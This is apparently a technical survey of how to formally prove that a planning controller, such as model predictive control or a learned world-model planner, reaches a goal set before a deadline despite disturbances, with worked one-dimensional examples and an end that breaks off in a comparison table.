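# Formal verification that a planning controller reaches its goal within a deadline

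## What has to be proved: the goal, the deadline and the closed loop

A planning controller is a program that chooses actions for a system, such as a robot or spacecraft, by predicting where different courses of action would lead and following the one with the best predicted outcome. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer doing most of the work, that a system meets a requirement in every case the stated assumptions allow. The requirement here is that the controller brings the system from any possible starting state into a set of goal states before a deadline.

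Engineers often check such requirements by simulation. They sample starting states and disturbances, run the controller and count the failures. In *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, Silva and Silvestre (2026) want a stronger guarantee for a spacecraft approaching a docking point. The spacecraft can start anywhere in a region of positions and velocities, and no finite number of simulations can cover every state in that region. A proof can, but only if someone first states exactly what it must establish, and for planners that statement is easy to get slightly wrong.

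### States, actions and planners

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For the docking spacecraft it holds three relative positions and three relative velocities. The *action* u is whatever the controller can set, such as a thruster impulse. The world adds a *disturbance* w, which the controller does not choose. Time runs in steps, and the real system moves by some rule

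x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)).

A *dynamics model* is a function, or a probability distribution, that predicts the next state from the present state and action. Some dynamics models come from physics, while those fitted to data are called *learned* models. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), the hard part is choosing actions when the dynamics are known, but when they are unknown the agent must also find out how its surroundings behave. Many recent robot planners use a learned model that compresses camera images into a vector and predicts the next vector.

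The planning controller, or planner, searches over sequences of actions, runs each through the dynamics model, and scores the result. The number of steps it looks ahead is the *planning horizon* H. In *model predictive control* (MPC), the planner works out a plan H steps long, applies only the first action, observes the new state, and plans again. In practice, planners may replan less often. The robot planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) may carry out several actions before it replans, and the one in *Causal-JEPA* (2026) carries out all 25 actions of its plan before it observes the state again.

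The *deadline* T is the number of steps within which the system must reach the goal. It is part of the requirement and is separate from the horizon H, which is a setting inside the planner. The planner may have no representation of T. If the horizon is five steps and the deadline is two hundred, for example, none of the planner's individual plans has to come near the goal.

Write π(x) for the action that the planner applies in state x. Putting the planner and the real system together gives the *closed loop*,

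x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k)),

in which each action responds to the state that actually occurred. This is the object of the proof. A fixed list of actions, worked out in advance and played back blindly, is an *open-loop* plan. In their survey Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, note that an open-loop plan is enough when a system executes its commands perfectly, and that feedback becomes necessary once disturbances can push it off course.

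### An example in one dimension

Take a system whose state is a single number, with

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), |u| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ ε.

The planner's model leaves out w, so the planner predicts that the next state will be x + u and picks the u that minimizes |x + u|. It predicts only one step ahead, so H = 1. The start set is X0 = [4, 5] and the goal set is G = [−0.5, 0.5].

The minimisation has an explicit solution. If x is more than 1 away from zero, the planner moves a full unit towards zero. If x is within 1 of zero, it picks u = −x, which makes the predicted next state zero.

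When ε = 0, the model is perfect. From a start x(0) between 4 and 5, the state after three steps is x(0) − 3, which is at least 1. The first four actions are therefore all −1, and x(4) = x(0) − 4 lies between 0 and 1. The fifth action brings the state to 0. Starts from 4 up to 4.5 are already in G at step 4, and those above 4.5 need the fifth step. The requirement therefore holds for T = 5 but fails for T = 4, with the run 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 as a counterexample.

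### The property and its near relatives

In general form, the property to prove is this:

**for every x(0) in X0, and every sequence of allowed disturbances w(0), …, w(T−1), there is a step k ≤ T with x(k) in G.**

A run that starts in G counts as arriving at step zero, as it also does in *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026). The step k comes after the start and the disturbances in the statement, so it may depend on both, and different runs may arrive at different times.

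Temporal logic, a notation for requirements on sequences of states, has a compact form for this. Its plainest version, linear temporal logic, has the operators "eventually" and "always" but no clock. As Yin and colleagues explain, metric temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator, and signal temporal logic carries the same idea over to real-valued quantities such as positions. The property above becomes "eventually within [0, T], x is in G". Several other requirements sound much the same in conversation and are different theorems:

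| Requirement | What must hold in every allowed run | Temporal-logic form |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive by T | x is in G at some step up to T | eventually[0,T] (x in G) |
| In G exactly at T | x is in G at step T, whatever happened earlier | eventually[T,T] (x in G) |
| Reach and stay | x enters G by step T and never leaves again | eventually[0,T] always (x in G) |
| Reach-avoid | x enters G by step T and touches no forbidden state before that | (x not forbidden) until[0,T] (x in G) |
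| Arrive with probability at least p | no single run decides it: from each start, the runs that arrive by T have total probability p or more | Prob( eventually[0,T] (x in G) ) ≥ p |

Whether the goal must be met at some step up to T or at step T itself depends on the task, as two standard test problems show. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) verify a controller for an underpowered car that must reach the top of a hill at some step up to T. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, they require the pole to be upright at step T itself, because having been upright earlier doesn't count as success. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0, the two requirements are equivalent, because a state at zero stays at zero.

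The "until" formula in the table's reach-avoid row requires the system to avoid the bad region only until it reaches G. Yin and colleagues write reach-avoid as "eventually goal, and always not bad", which requires the system to stay out of the bad region after arrival too.

The probabilistic version needs a distribution over disturbances, while the others need only a bound on them. It also needs an explicit deadline, because a system that eventually reaches its goal with probability one may still be unlikely to reach it in time. The controller in *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) satisfies a condition under which the system always has at least some fixed chance of making progress, so the system eventually enters its target with probability one. A process that arrives with probability 0.1 at each step also eventually arrives with probability one, but its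 probability of arriving within five steps is about 0.41.

Many definitions in the literature describe what the best possible controller could achieve, not what the controller being verified does. *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* concerns whether some admissible control sequence leads from each start to the target. The value function in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) can be read as the largest probability of reaching the target before the forbidden set within the time that remains. A favorable result in either case shows that the task is possible, but not that a given planner, with its own horizon, cost function and search procedure, accomplishes it.

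### Why arrival is not safety turned around

Most verification research concerns safety, meaning that the system never enters a bad set. Proving that the system reaches its goal is a different problem, which can't be solved by just putting the goal in place of the bad set.

*Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2026) treats a requirement as a set of permitted runs. A controller meets the requirement when every run of its closed loop belongs to that set. For a set A, the requirement "always in A" is the intersection, over all steps M, of the sets of runs that are in A at step M, and "eventually in A" is the union of those sets.

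Safety splits into separate checks, one per step, because a collection of runs lies inside an intersection exactly when it lies inside each member. Each check needs only the set of states the system could occupy at that step. Unions do not split this way, because the runs can lie inside a union without all lying inside any one of its members.

This happens in the example if a cruder controller that always applies u = −1 replaces the planner, still with ε = 0. The possible states fill [0, 1] at step 4 and [−1, 0] at step 5. Neither interval fits inside G = [−0.5, 0.5], and neither does the interval at any other step. Yet every run passes through G by step 5, because starts up to 4.5 are there at step 4 and the rest are there at step 5. A verifier that keeps one set of possible states per step, without tracking which run each state belongs to, cannot prove this property. It has to split the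 start set at 4.5 or record which runs have already arrived.

The planner in the example avoids the problem because it holds the state at zero after reaching it, so a single check at step 5 covers every trajectory. Arrival is easier to verify for controllers that brake and stop than for controllers that fly through a gate.

### What a deadline changes

Without a deadline, a run that has gone a thousand steps without reaching G has not failed, because it might reach G at step 1,001. Plain "eventually" is a liveness property. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç) gives the standard distinction that a finite stretch of a run can always expose a violation of a safety property but never a violation of a liveness property. With a deadline T, the first T + 1 states show whether the run reached G in time. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) had already observed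 that a promise of something good within a certain time has many characteristics of safety.

A computer can search for a violation by trying to solve one formula with a variable for every state, action and disturbance up to step T. The formula requires that x(0) lie in X0, that each state follow from the previous one under the closed loop, that each disturbance be allowed, and that no state from step 0 to step T lie in G. A solution is a run that misses the deadline. If a solver shows that none exists, the property holds. Chang and colleagues do this for the hill-climbing car, whose dynamics contain no disturbance.

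Although the formula is finite, it can take a long time to check because it contains a fresh copy of the controller for each step. For a network with one hidden neuron, Chang and colleagues found that verification took more than 60,000 seconds once T exceeded 38. Converting the network to an equivalent decision tree raised the largest T they could verify in that time to 64. For the pole on the cart, they could not verify any controller they tried beyond T = 10 in that time.

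Without a deadline, the problem is undecidable in general. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a system under a neural-network controller ever reaches a target set. In the proof, the network carries out one step of a simple computer with two counters, and reaching the target means that the computer halts. The controlled system only adopts the controller's output as its next state, and it starts from a single point. With one start and no disturbance, there is only one run, so the result also applies to guarantees that every run arrives. Fixing the number of steps removes this difficulty for suitable systems. A network built from the common ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input) maps a region with flat faces to a finite collection of such regions. If the system's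 own dynamics do the same, a computer can work out every state possible at step k.

A deadline helps less reliably in continuous time when the system also switches between modes. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) reports that a time limit makes reachability decidable for one class of such systems, but that it is undecidable if the class also allows negative rates of change. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, avoid this problem by relaxing the question. Their procedure answers either that the system is safe within the bounds, which is exact, or that it would be unsafe under some numerical perturbation no larger than a chosen δ. This relaxation loses very little for engineering purposes, because a safety guarantee that fails under a tiny perturbation is of little use.

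### Certificates, and what they can miss

A *certificate* is a mathematical object that proves the property once certain conditions on it have been checked. It may be a sequence of sets, a function on states, or a numerical bound. Finding one can take heavy computation or guesswork, but the guarantee depends only on whether the conditions hold.

A verification method is *sound* if, given its assumptions, it never declares a false property proved. Simulation is not sound because it leaves the states that no run has visited unexamined. Silva and Silvestre describe sampling as exploring the possible states "from the inside", with each run adding a state the system can reach.

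*Conservatism* is the opposite failing, in which slack makes a sound method fail to prove things that are true. One source is arithmetic. A method that computes slightly too large a set at each step carries the excess into the next, until, as Silva and Silvestre put it, containment becomes unprovable "for a reason that has nothing to do with the controller". Another source is the choice of condition. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) proves arrival by finding, for each start, one step at which the system is in the goal under all disturbances. This is a stronger condition than the property stated above. For example, a drone crossing a narrow goal region might be inside it only at step 4 with a tailwind and only at step 5 with a headwind. It always arrives, but no single step works for both winds. A failed proof therefore leaves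 the question open, unless the method also produces a run that misses the deadline.

### Three gaps between a plan and a proof

A planner's predicted trajectory may end at the goal, but that does not prove the controller will get there. The prediction is nearly enough in the one-dimensional example with ε = 0, where the minimisation is exact and the model is perfect. Even there, the argument for step 5 had to follow the closed loop through five separate decisions. For realistic planners, a proof has to close three gaps.

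An MPC planner replans as it runs and discards most of each plan, so the system usually does not follow the planned trajectory that ended at the goal.

Another is imperfect optimisation. The planner in *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) uses a common search procedure, the cross-entropy method. It samples action sequences at random, keeps the best few, samples again around those, and stops after a fixed number of rounds. *Causal-JEPA* draws 300 candidates each time it plans. Nothing ensures that the best sequence is among them, so a theorem that assumes the planner finds the true minimiser does not apply to the controller that actually runs. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a robot arm with a single-level planner never succeeded at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, a task in which the arm must first move away from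 the goal. Adding a second, coarser level of planning on top of the same low-level model design raised success to 70% with a cup and 60% with a box, which suggests that the search caused the failures more than the model's predictions did.

The remaining gap is model error. The usual remedy is to include the difference between model and reality in the disturbance, which the example writes as w, with bound ε. Silva and Silvestre do this for the spacecraft, and the bound depends heavily on where the system is. Over one sampling period, their model is off by 0.31 metres at a separation of 2 kilometres and by 115 metres at 100 kilometres.

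A proof has to bound each source of failure separately, but the sources are hard to tell apart in experiments. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the single-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* succeeded 84% of the time when start and goal were 25 steps apart and 17% of the time when they were 75 steps apart. The paper attributes long-horizon failures to compounding prediction errors and an exponentially growing search space, but the success rates alone don't show how much each contributed.

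## Why a plan that ends at the goal does not prove arrival

A planner can have a perfect model and an exact optimizer, find a plan to the goal every time it replans, and still never arrive. This happens when each new plan has a later arrival time than the previous one. A proof of arrival for a controller that replans therefore has to compare each plan with the one before it.

### A bound on the goal's reward

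An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-Based Planning Agents*, try to ensure arrival by designing the reward. Every state s has a nonnegative reward r(s). The planner looks for the sequence of H actions with the largest predicted total of γ^t r(s_t), where the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. It applies the first action, then plans again. They ask whether the agent gets from its starting state to a goal state within J steps with probability 1.

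The paper assumes a deterministic system and a model that predicts every reward correctly. For its main claim, it also assumes that the planner examines every trajectory the agent could follow and always finds the best one. These assumptions rule out model error and imperfect optimization, leaving only the effect of replanning.

An and colleagues then give two conditions:

- The goal lies in the *forward reachable set*, the set of states the agent can get to within J steps.
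- Some trajectory that contains the goal has a higher total reward than every trajectory that misses it.

They present both as necessary, and as sufficient for a planner that searches exhaustively. A designer can satisfy the second condition by making the goal's reward large enough:

**γ^J r(goal) > the total discounted reward of any trajectory that misses the goal.**

The left side is the minimum value of a trajectory that reaches the goal, because it reaches the goal by step J and no other reward is negative. The bound is meant to replace giving the goal an arbitrary large reward such as 9999, which can fail if another state has a similarly large reward.

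The conclusion that the agent reaches the goal rests on a proof that trajectories containing the goal score higher than all others. It would follow if the agent carried out its whole plan, but this agent carries out one action and then chooses again. The paper's extension to several goals, ranked by preference, relies on the same inference.

### A counterexample: waiting forever

A counterexample constructed for this report shows that the bound is not sufficient. An agent can either wait, which leaves it where it is and earns a reward of 1, or go, which takes it to the goal, earns 10 and ends the task. The planner looks three steps ahead, the deadline is also three steps (H = J = 3), and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

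Both conditions hold. The goal is one step away, and the only trajectory that misses it earns 3, which is less than 10. The planner has four plans to compare:

| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| go | 10 |
| wait, go | 11 |
| wait, wait, go | 12 |
| wait, wait, wait | 3 |

The planner picks "wait, wait, go" and applies only the first action, so the agent waits. The agent is still in the same state, so when the planner looks three steps ahead again, it finds the same best plan and the agent waits again. The agent therefore waits forever, even though every plan ends at the goal.

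Discounting helps only if it is strong enough. Going straight to the goal earns 10, while waiting one step first earns 1 + 10γ, so the controller keeps delaying whenever γ exceeds 0.9. The reward bound holds throughout that range. At γ = 0.95, its two sides are 8.57 and 2.85.

In general, if waiting gives a reward of w and reaching the goal gives a reward of R, this planner delays when w > (1 − γ)R. Raising R above w/(1 − γ) therefore prevents the delay, but that threshold can be far above the reward the bound requires. With γ = 1, no finite R is enough.

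A planner can delay forever even when waiting earns nothing, so a reward for waiting, which totals w/(1 − γ) if the planner waits forever, is not the only possible cause. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can either move right for no reward or move up and collect one. The reward for moving up grows slightly with each step of delay, reaching 2/3 at the second step and approaching 1. An agent that always looks two steps ahead plans to move right and then up. At the next step it makes the same plan, so it moves right forever and earns nothing.

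Something similar has happened with a real search algorithm. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017), a tree-search planner with an exact model could take a reward of 4 at any step or work for six steps towards a reward of 1,000. The planner used hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + κt. With κ = 1.8, it planned at each of the 200 steps to take the 4 now and then go for the 1,000. It never went for the 1,000, and collected 792 in total when 33,000 was available. Only one of the eleven values of κ tested produced this behavior, so it may be uncommon. But a guarantee has to exclude it, and a few test runs at other settings would have missed it.

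### Committing to the plan, or counting down

The simplest fix is to carry out the whole plan before planning again. The waiting agent would then wait twice, go, and arrive at step 3. The *Causal-JEPA* planner carries out each of its 25-action plans in full.

The drawback is that the controller can't correct errors along the way. In the one-dimensional example, the system starts at 5 and the initial plan is five moves of −1. If the disturbance is +0.2 at every step, following that plan without replanning leaves the system at 1.0 after five steps, outside the goal set [−0.5, 0.5], and the system then drifts further away. With replanning, the system is also at 1.0 after five steps, but the controller applies another −1 and the system reaches 0.2 one step later.

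*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems* (Ding, Lazar and Belta, 2012) presents a controller that replans at every step, for a related reason. The robot collects rewards that appear and fade as it travels, and an earlier controller could not react to them because it completed each plan before making another. In a 100-step simulation, the new controller collected more rewards than the earlier one.

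A planner can keep replanning and still arrive if its horizon shrinks with the time that remains. At step k it plans only T − k steps ahead. With T = 3, the waiting example runs like this:

| Step | Best plan, horizon always 3 | Best plan, shrinking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait, wait, go (12) | wait, wait, go (12) |
| 1 | wait, wait, go (12) | wait, go (11) |
| 2 | wait, wait, go (12) | go (10) |
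| 3 | wait, wait, go (12) | already at the goal |

When a planner counts rewards only a fixed number of steps ahead, each step adds a new date to those it considers, and that new date makes another delay attractive. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay consistent over time in every environment if and only if the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as time passes. A fixed end date meets this condition, but a horizon that moves with the agent does not.

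With a shrinking horizon, the reward bound is also enough to guarantee arrival, provided the model and the optimizer are exact. Whatever plan the planner chooses at step k, the actions already taken plus the new plan have the same total reward as the best plan at step 0, so the trajectory the agent follows is itself one of the best from the start. If every trajectory that misses the goal scores worse than some trajectory that reaches it, the agent must reach the goal by the deadline. An and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for a planner whose horizon starts at J and decreases by one at each step.

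This repair requires the planner to look all the way to the deadline at the start, so a planner with a horizon of five steps and a deadline of two hundred can't use it. A disturbance late in the run can also leave the system too far from the goal to reach it in the remaining steps. Quartullo, Bianchini and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust variable-horizon MPC with adaptive terminal constraints* that engineers have used shrinking horizons to land helicopters on ships and to run trains efficiently. Of the minimum-time and shrinking-horizon papers they survey, only the one on trains accounts for any uncertainty.

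### Constraining where each plan ends

MPC designers usually add a *terminal constraint*, which requires the last state of every plan to lie in a chosen set. They then need *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the planner can now find a plan that satisfies all constraints, it can also find one at the next step.

*Variable Horizon Model Predictive Control* (Shekhar, 2012) gives the standard proof. It drops the first action of the old plan, which the controller has already applied. The remaining actions, called the tail, are one short of the fixed horizon, so the proof appends another. The extended plan can satisfy the terminal constraint only if some allowed action keeps the system inside the terminal set. The terminal set must therefore be *invariant*, meaning that a system that starts inside it can stay inside it.

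Neither the terminal constraint nor recursive feasibility implies arrival. The waiting agent satisfies both, because each of its plans ends at the goal and it can always find another. The standard theory also requires the minimized objective value to decrease over time, which makes the state converge to the desired point. But convergence as time goes to infinity does not guarantee arrival by a deadline.

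A terminal constraint can force arrival if it gets stricter from one plan to the next. In Ding and colleagues' method, the system moves on a finite graph, and each state has a number V, its distance along the graph from the goal. While the plans are too short to reach the goal, each new plan must end at a smaller V than the last one. Such a plan always exists, because the planner can keep the tail of the old plan and add one step towards the goal. V has finitely many values, so eventually some plan reaches the goal. From then on, if the last plan reached the goal at its i-th step, the new one must be at the goal at step i − 1. In the waiting example, this rule would allow "wait, wait, go" at first, then "wait, go", then "go".

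Ding and colleagues prove that the system eventually arrives, and their argument also gives a deadline, because the number of steps can't exceed the number of distinct values of V plus the horizon. In their simulation of a surveillance task, with 1,200 combined states of robot and mission and a horizon of 4, that limit is at most about 1,200 steps, and the robot completed its first round in 55 steps.

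Ren, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Reach-avoid Analysis*, do something similar for continuous states. They compute a function v that is positive at the start, is at most M in the goal, and grows by at least a factor λ > 1 at every step outside the goal under some known controller. At each replan, the value of v at the end of the new plan must be at least λ times its value at the end of the previous plan. Because v can't exceed M, the system must arrive within log_λ(M/v(x0)) steps. As soon as a plan reaches the goal, the controller stops replanning and carries that plan out, so it can't postpone arrival at the last minute.

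The deadline this gives can be very loose. Ren and colleagues use λ = 1.001 and M = 1 in all their examples, and recommend keeping λ close to 1 because that enlarges the region from which they can show that arrival is possible. If v(x0) were 0.1, the bound would be about 2,300 steps. The method also needs an exact model without disturbances and a controller already known to reach the goal from the given start. The examples have only two or three state variables and took 6 to 31 seconds to compute. An earlier method ran for more than two and a half hours on one of them without finishing.

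### Letting the planner choose its horizon

Some goals are places where the system cannot rest. A spacecraft approaching another may have to reach a certain position at a certain relative velocity, and since that velocity isn't zero, it would coast straight out of the goal region if the two did not connect. Richards and How (2006), in *Robust variable horizon model predictive control for vehicle maneuvering*, building on work they began in 2003, guarantee arrival in such goals despite bounded disturbances. Their planner chooses the length N of each plan along with its actions. The plan must end in the goal set, and the planner minimizes

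C = N + ρ × (total size of the actions),

where the second term stands for fuel and ρ sets its weight.

Without disturbances, the proof is short. After the first action, the tail of the old plan is a complete plan of length N − 1. Nothing has to be appended to it, so the goal doesn't have to be invariant. The tail's cost is at least 1 lower than the old plan's, and the new best plan's cost is no higher than the tail's. The best plan's cost, C, therefore falls by at least 1 at each step, and since it can't be negative, the system must arrive after a finite number of steps.

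The same reasoning explains what went wrong for the waiting agent. Dropping the first "wait" from its plan lowered the plan's score from 12 to 11, and a new plan with another delay scored 12 again. If the score penalizes time outside the goal, adding a delay can't raise it in this way.

Disturbances complicate the argument, because the system doesn't land exactly where the plan predicted. For linear systems, as Shekhar restates it, the proof then goes as follows:

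1. The controller applies the first action of a plan of length N, and the disturbance puts the system at a distance w from the predicted state.
2. A feedback rule fixed in advance corrects the remaining actions, so that the deviation from the old plan follows a known course and dies out.
3. The corrected tail satisfies the constraints because the old plan left room for it. The planner tightens its constraints in advance, and uses smaller sets of allowed states and actions, and a smaller goal, for steps further ahead. A plan that satisfies the constraints for j + 1 steps ahead will, after one disturbance and its correction, satisfy those for j steps ahead. The corrected tail is therefore a valid plan of length N − 1.
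4. The tail saves 1 because it is shorter, but the corrections may use extra fuel. Let η be 1 minus ρ times the largest total correction that any allowed disturbance can require. If η is positive, the cost of the best plan falls by at least η at every step.
5. The system therefore arrives within C*(x0)/η steps, rounded down, where C*(x0) is the cost of the best plan from the starting state.

To prove that the controller reaches the goal by a deadline T from every state in a start set X0, it is enough to show that the planner can find a first plan from each of those states and that this bound on arrival time never exceeds T.

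In the one-dimensional example, let the disturbance be at most 0.1 and let each correction cancel the last disturbance completely. The planner may use a full unit of action now but only 0.9 at later steps, and it must aim for [−0.4, 0.4] instead of [−0.5, 0.5]. From a start at 5, the plan must cover 4.6, which is exactly 1 + 4 × 0.9, so the shortest plan has five steps, and no other start in [4, 5] needs more. With ρ = 0, η is 1, and the system reaches the goal within five steps from every start, whatever the disturbances. The bound is exact here because a constant disturbance of +0.1 produces the run 5, 4.1, 3.2, 2.3, 1.4, 0.5, which reaches the edge of the goal at the fifth step.

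With ρ = 1, C* becomes 5 + 4.6 = 9.6 and η falls to 0.9. This loosens the guaranteed bound to 10 steps, although the system still arrives within five.

As this example shows, a system that is not deterministic can be guaranteed to reach its goal with probability 1 when the goal region is large compared with the disturbance. This contradicts An and colleagues, who write that such a guarantee is impossible unless the system is deterministic. Their claim may be right when the goal is a single exact state and the disturbance can always push the system off it.

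### Tighter goals and changing systems

Richards and How's method can leave the system far from the center of its target, because it sizes the goal region for the worst disturbances over the whole maneuver. Quartullo and colleagues reduce this distance by adjusting the terminal set during the run. At each step, their planner first looks for a plan that ends exactly on the target. If there is none, or if the objective value has not fallen by a set amount since the last step, the planner enlarges the terminal set just enough to make the remaining steps of the old plan, once corrected, valid. It also requires the new plan to be at least one step shorter. In simulations of a satellite meeting a tumbling object, the median final distance was 6 cm, compared with 97 cm for the older method.

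Much of that improvement becomes known only during the run. A proof made beforehand must allow for the terminal set starting to grow at the first step, so it must use a larger goal region than the runs usually need.

The arrival bound is also loose. In 300 simulated runs of a simpler system, arrival took 13 steps on average, while the bound averaged 73. The minimum-time version is more useful for a strict deadline. It drops the terms for fuel and distance from the target, so the length of the plan falls by at least one at every step, and the length of the first plan bounds the arrival time.

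Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems*, use a shrinking planning horizon for systems whose dynamics change abruptly at times the planner can't foresee. The horizon resets at each change, then shrinks by one per step until it reaches a minimum length. In their illustration, it shrinks from five steps to two. While it shrinks, the constraints force the system into an intermediate set within three steps, provided no further change occurs. The plan made at the moment of the change also reaches the final set in five steps, but once the horizon stays at two, the constraints alone don't prevent later plans from postponing that arrival. For this last stage, Zhao and colleagues prove asymptotic stability, which does not guarantee arrival by a deadline.

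All the variable-horizon results here are for linear systems with known bounds on any disturbance. The argument that the cost falls requires only that each new plan cost no more than the corrected tail of the previous one, so the optimizer doesn't have to find the best plan. A planner that samples action sequences at random won't reliably find a plan that meets this condition, but a designer can include the corrected tail among the candidates. The bound then still holds, with the cost of the first plan in place of C*(x0), if the first plan satisfies the tightened constraints and the planner rejects any later candidate that violates them or costs more than the tail.

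## Representing the planner so that a verifier can bound it

Richards and How's arrival proof applies to planners whose designers built in the right constraints. Verifying a planner without them requires knowing which action it would choose in every state the system might visit. This is difficult because π(x) is usually the result of an optimization that the computer solves afresh in each state, rather than a formula. The minimization in the one-dimensional example was simple enough to solve by hand. For most planners, the proof needs some other description of π, and the choice of description determines what the proof covers.

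### Optimality conditions in place of the optimizer

When the model and constraints are linear and the cost is linear or convex quadratic, a plan is optimal exactly when it satisfies the *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions*. These are equations and inequalities in the plan and one extra number per constraint, called a multiplier. A multiplier is zero unless the plan satisfies its constraint with equality.

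In the one-dimensional example, minimizing (x + u)² gives the same action as minimizing |x + u|. If λ is the multiplier for the limit u ≥ −1 and μ is the multiplier for u ≤ 1, the conditions are:

- 2(x + u) − λ + μ = 0
- −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0
- λ(u + 1) = 0 and μ(1 − u) = 0

The last line means that, for each limit, either the multiplier is zero or the action is at the limit. That leaves three cases: u = −x when −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, u = −1 when x > 1, and u = 1 when x < −1.

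Holaza, Takács and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Verification of Implicitly Defined MPC Feedback Laws*, give these conditions to a mixed-integer solver, which searches over real numbers and yes/no variables. Each yes/no variable records which half of an either-or condition holds. The solver looks for a starting state whose optimal plan leads into an unsafe set, and if none exists, the controller is safe. The conversion is exact, so it adds no conservatism. The same method can check that the controller reaches its goal on time by searching for a run that misses the deadline. For a box-shaped goal, this takes a few more yes/no variables per step to record which side of the box the state is on.

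One test of the method used a controller with an eight-step horizon for four connected water tanks. The two upper tanks could start anywhere within 0.2 m of their target levels. The solver checked whether any such starting state could push the level in a lower tank more than 0.05 m from its target, and took 1.0 second to find one that did.

Part of that speed comes from assuming that the system follows the first plan exactly, so that one set of KKT conditions describes the whole run. This holds if the model is exact, the horizon is long enough, and the cost at the end of the plan equals the cost of continuing optimally forever, because replanning then never changes the plan. Otherwise, the verifier needs a new copy of the KKT conditions for every step up to the deadline. In the tank problem, one copy has 96 limits on levels and inflows, each with two yes/no variables. A deadline of 20 steps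 would need more than 3,800 of these variables, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with their number.

An alternative is to solve all the cases in advance. This divides the state space into regions and gives the action in each region as a linear function of the state plus a constant, as in the three cases above. The resulting *piecewise-affine* law is also exact, and the verifier can analyze it without reference to optimization. But as Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen note in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, which grows with the horizon.

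For nonlinear models, the best plan is usually not the only one that satisfies the KKT conditions. Locally optimal plans satisfy them too, as do some plans that are not even locally optimal. Korda and Jones (2015), in *Stability and Performance Verification of Optimization-based Controllers*, prove properties that hold for every plan satisfying the conditions. Their proof therefore still holds if the optimizer gets stuck in a local optimum, but the proof attempt may fail because of plans the optimizer would never return. The method requires polynomial models and costs, and is practical only for problems of moderate size. In one test, they proved that an MPC controller eventually brings a vehicle suspension to rest, even when its mass is known only to within about 17%, but they did not prove a bound on how long this takes.

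### The optimizer as part of the system

Many planners stop after a fixed number of iterations, before they reach an optimum, so the KKT conditions don't describe what they do. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) verifies the iterations instead. The planner in the paper uses gradient descent. It starts with a plan in which every action is zero, changes the actions slightly in the direction that reduces the predicted cost J, and repeats this a fixed number of times.

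The method adds the unfinished plan to the state of the system. The *physical state* x is the state of the robot, and the *digital state* z holds all the actions in the plan. At each control step, the combined system does the following:

1. It resets z to zero.
2. It applies the update z ← z − α∇J(z, x) a fixed number of times, where α is the step size.
3. It applies the first action in z to the robot, which moves to its next physical state.

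This representation of the planner is an ordinary dynamical system with no optimization, so a verifier can compute its reachable sets. Resetting the starting plan to zero simplifies the analysis because the action would otherwise depend on earlier events as well as the current state, as it does in the many planners that save time by starting from the previous plan.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the planner minimizes (x + u)² with three gradient steps of size 1/4, and clips u to [−1, 1] after each one. It then picks u = −7x/8 when x is within 8/7 of zero, and otherwise moves a full unit towards zero. Tracing the three gradient steps proves that every run starting in [4, 5] is between 1/64 and 1/8 at time step 5, inside the goal, even though the planner doesn't always find the exact minimizer.

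For realistic robots, the verifier can't compute the sets exactly. Le and colleagues represent each quantity by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial with an interval that bounds its error. These intervals grow quickly because every gradient step includes a prediction over the whole horizon. In five seconds at ten control steps per second, their quadcopter planner takes 250 gradient steps and their cartpole planner takes 400.

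Part of the growth comes from treating related errors as independent. If e is an unknown error between −1 and 1, then e − e/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but a calculation that stores only intervals loses the connection between the two terms and gives −1.5 to 1.5. *Digital shrink wrapping* avoids this by replacing the error interval of each planned action with a new variable, which later steps can carry through their formulas. It doesn't change the physical variables. Standard shrink wrapping applies to all the variables at once, and in its simplest form it replaces the whole set with a box, which greatly overestimates the set in high dimensions. Before the robot moves, the digital method removes the extra variables and adds their effect back to the error intervals. *Symbolic remainders* apply the same idea to the predicted states inside each gradient calculation whenever their error intervals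 become too large.

| | Planar quadcopter | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state variables | 6 | 4 |
| Planning horizon H | 4 | 6 |
| Planned actions in the digital state | 8 | 6 |
| Gradient steps per plan | 5 | 8 |
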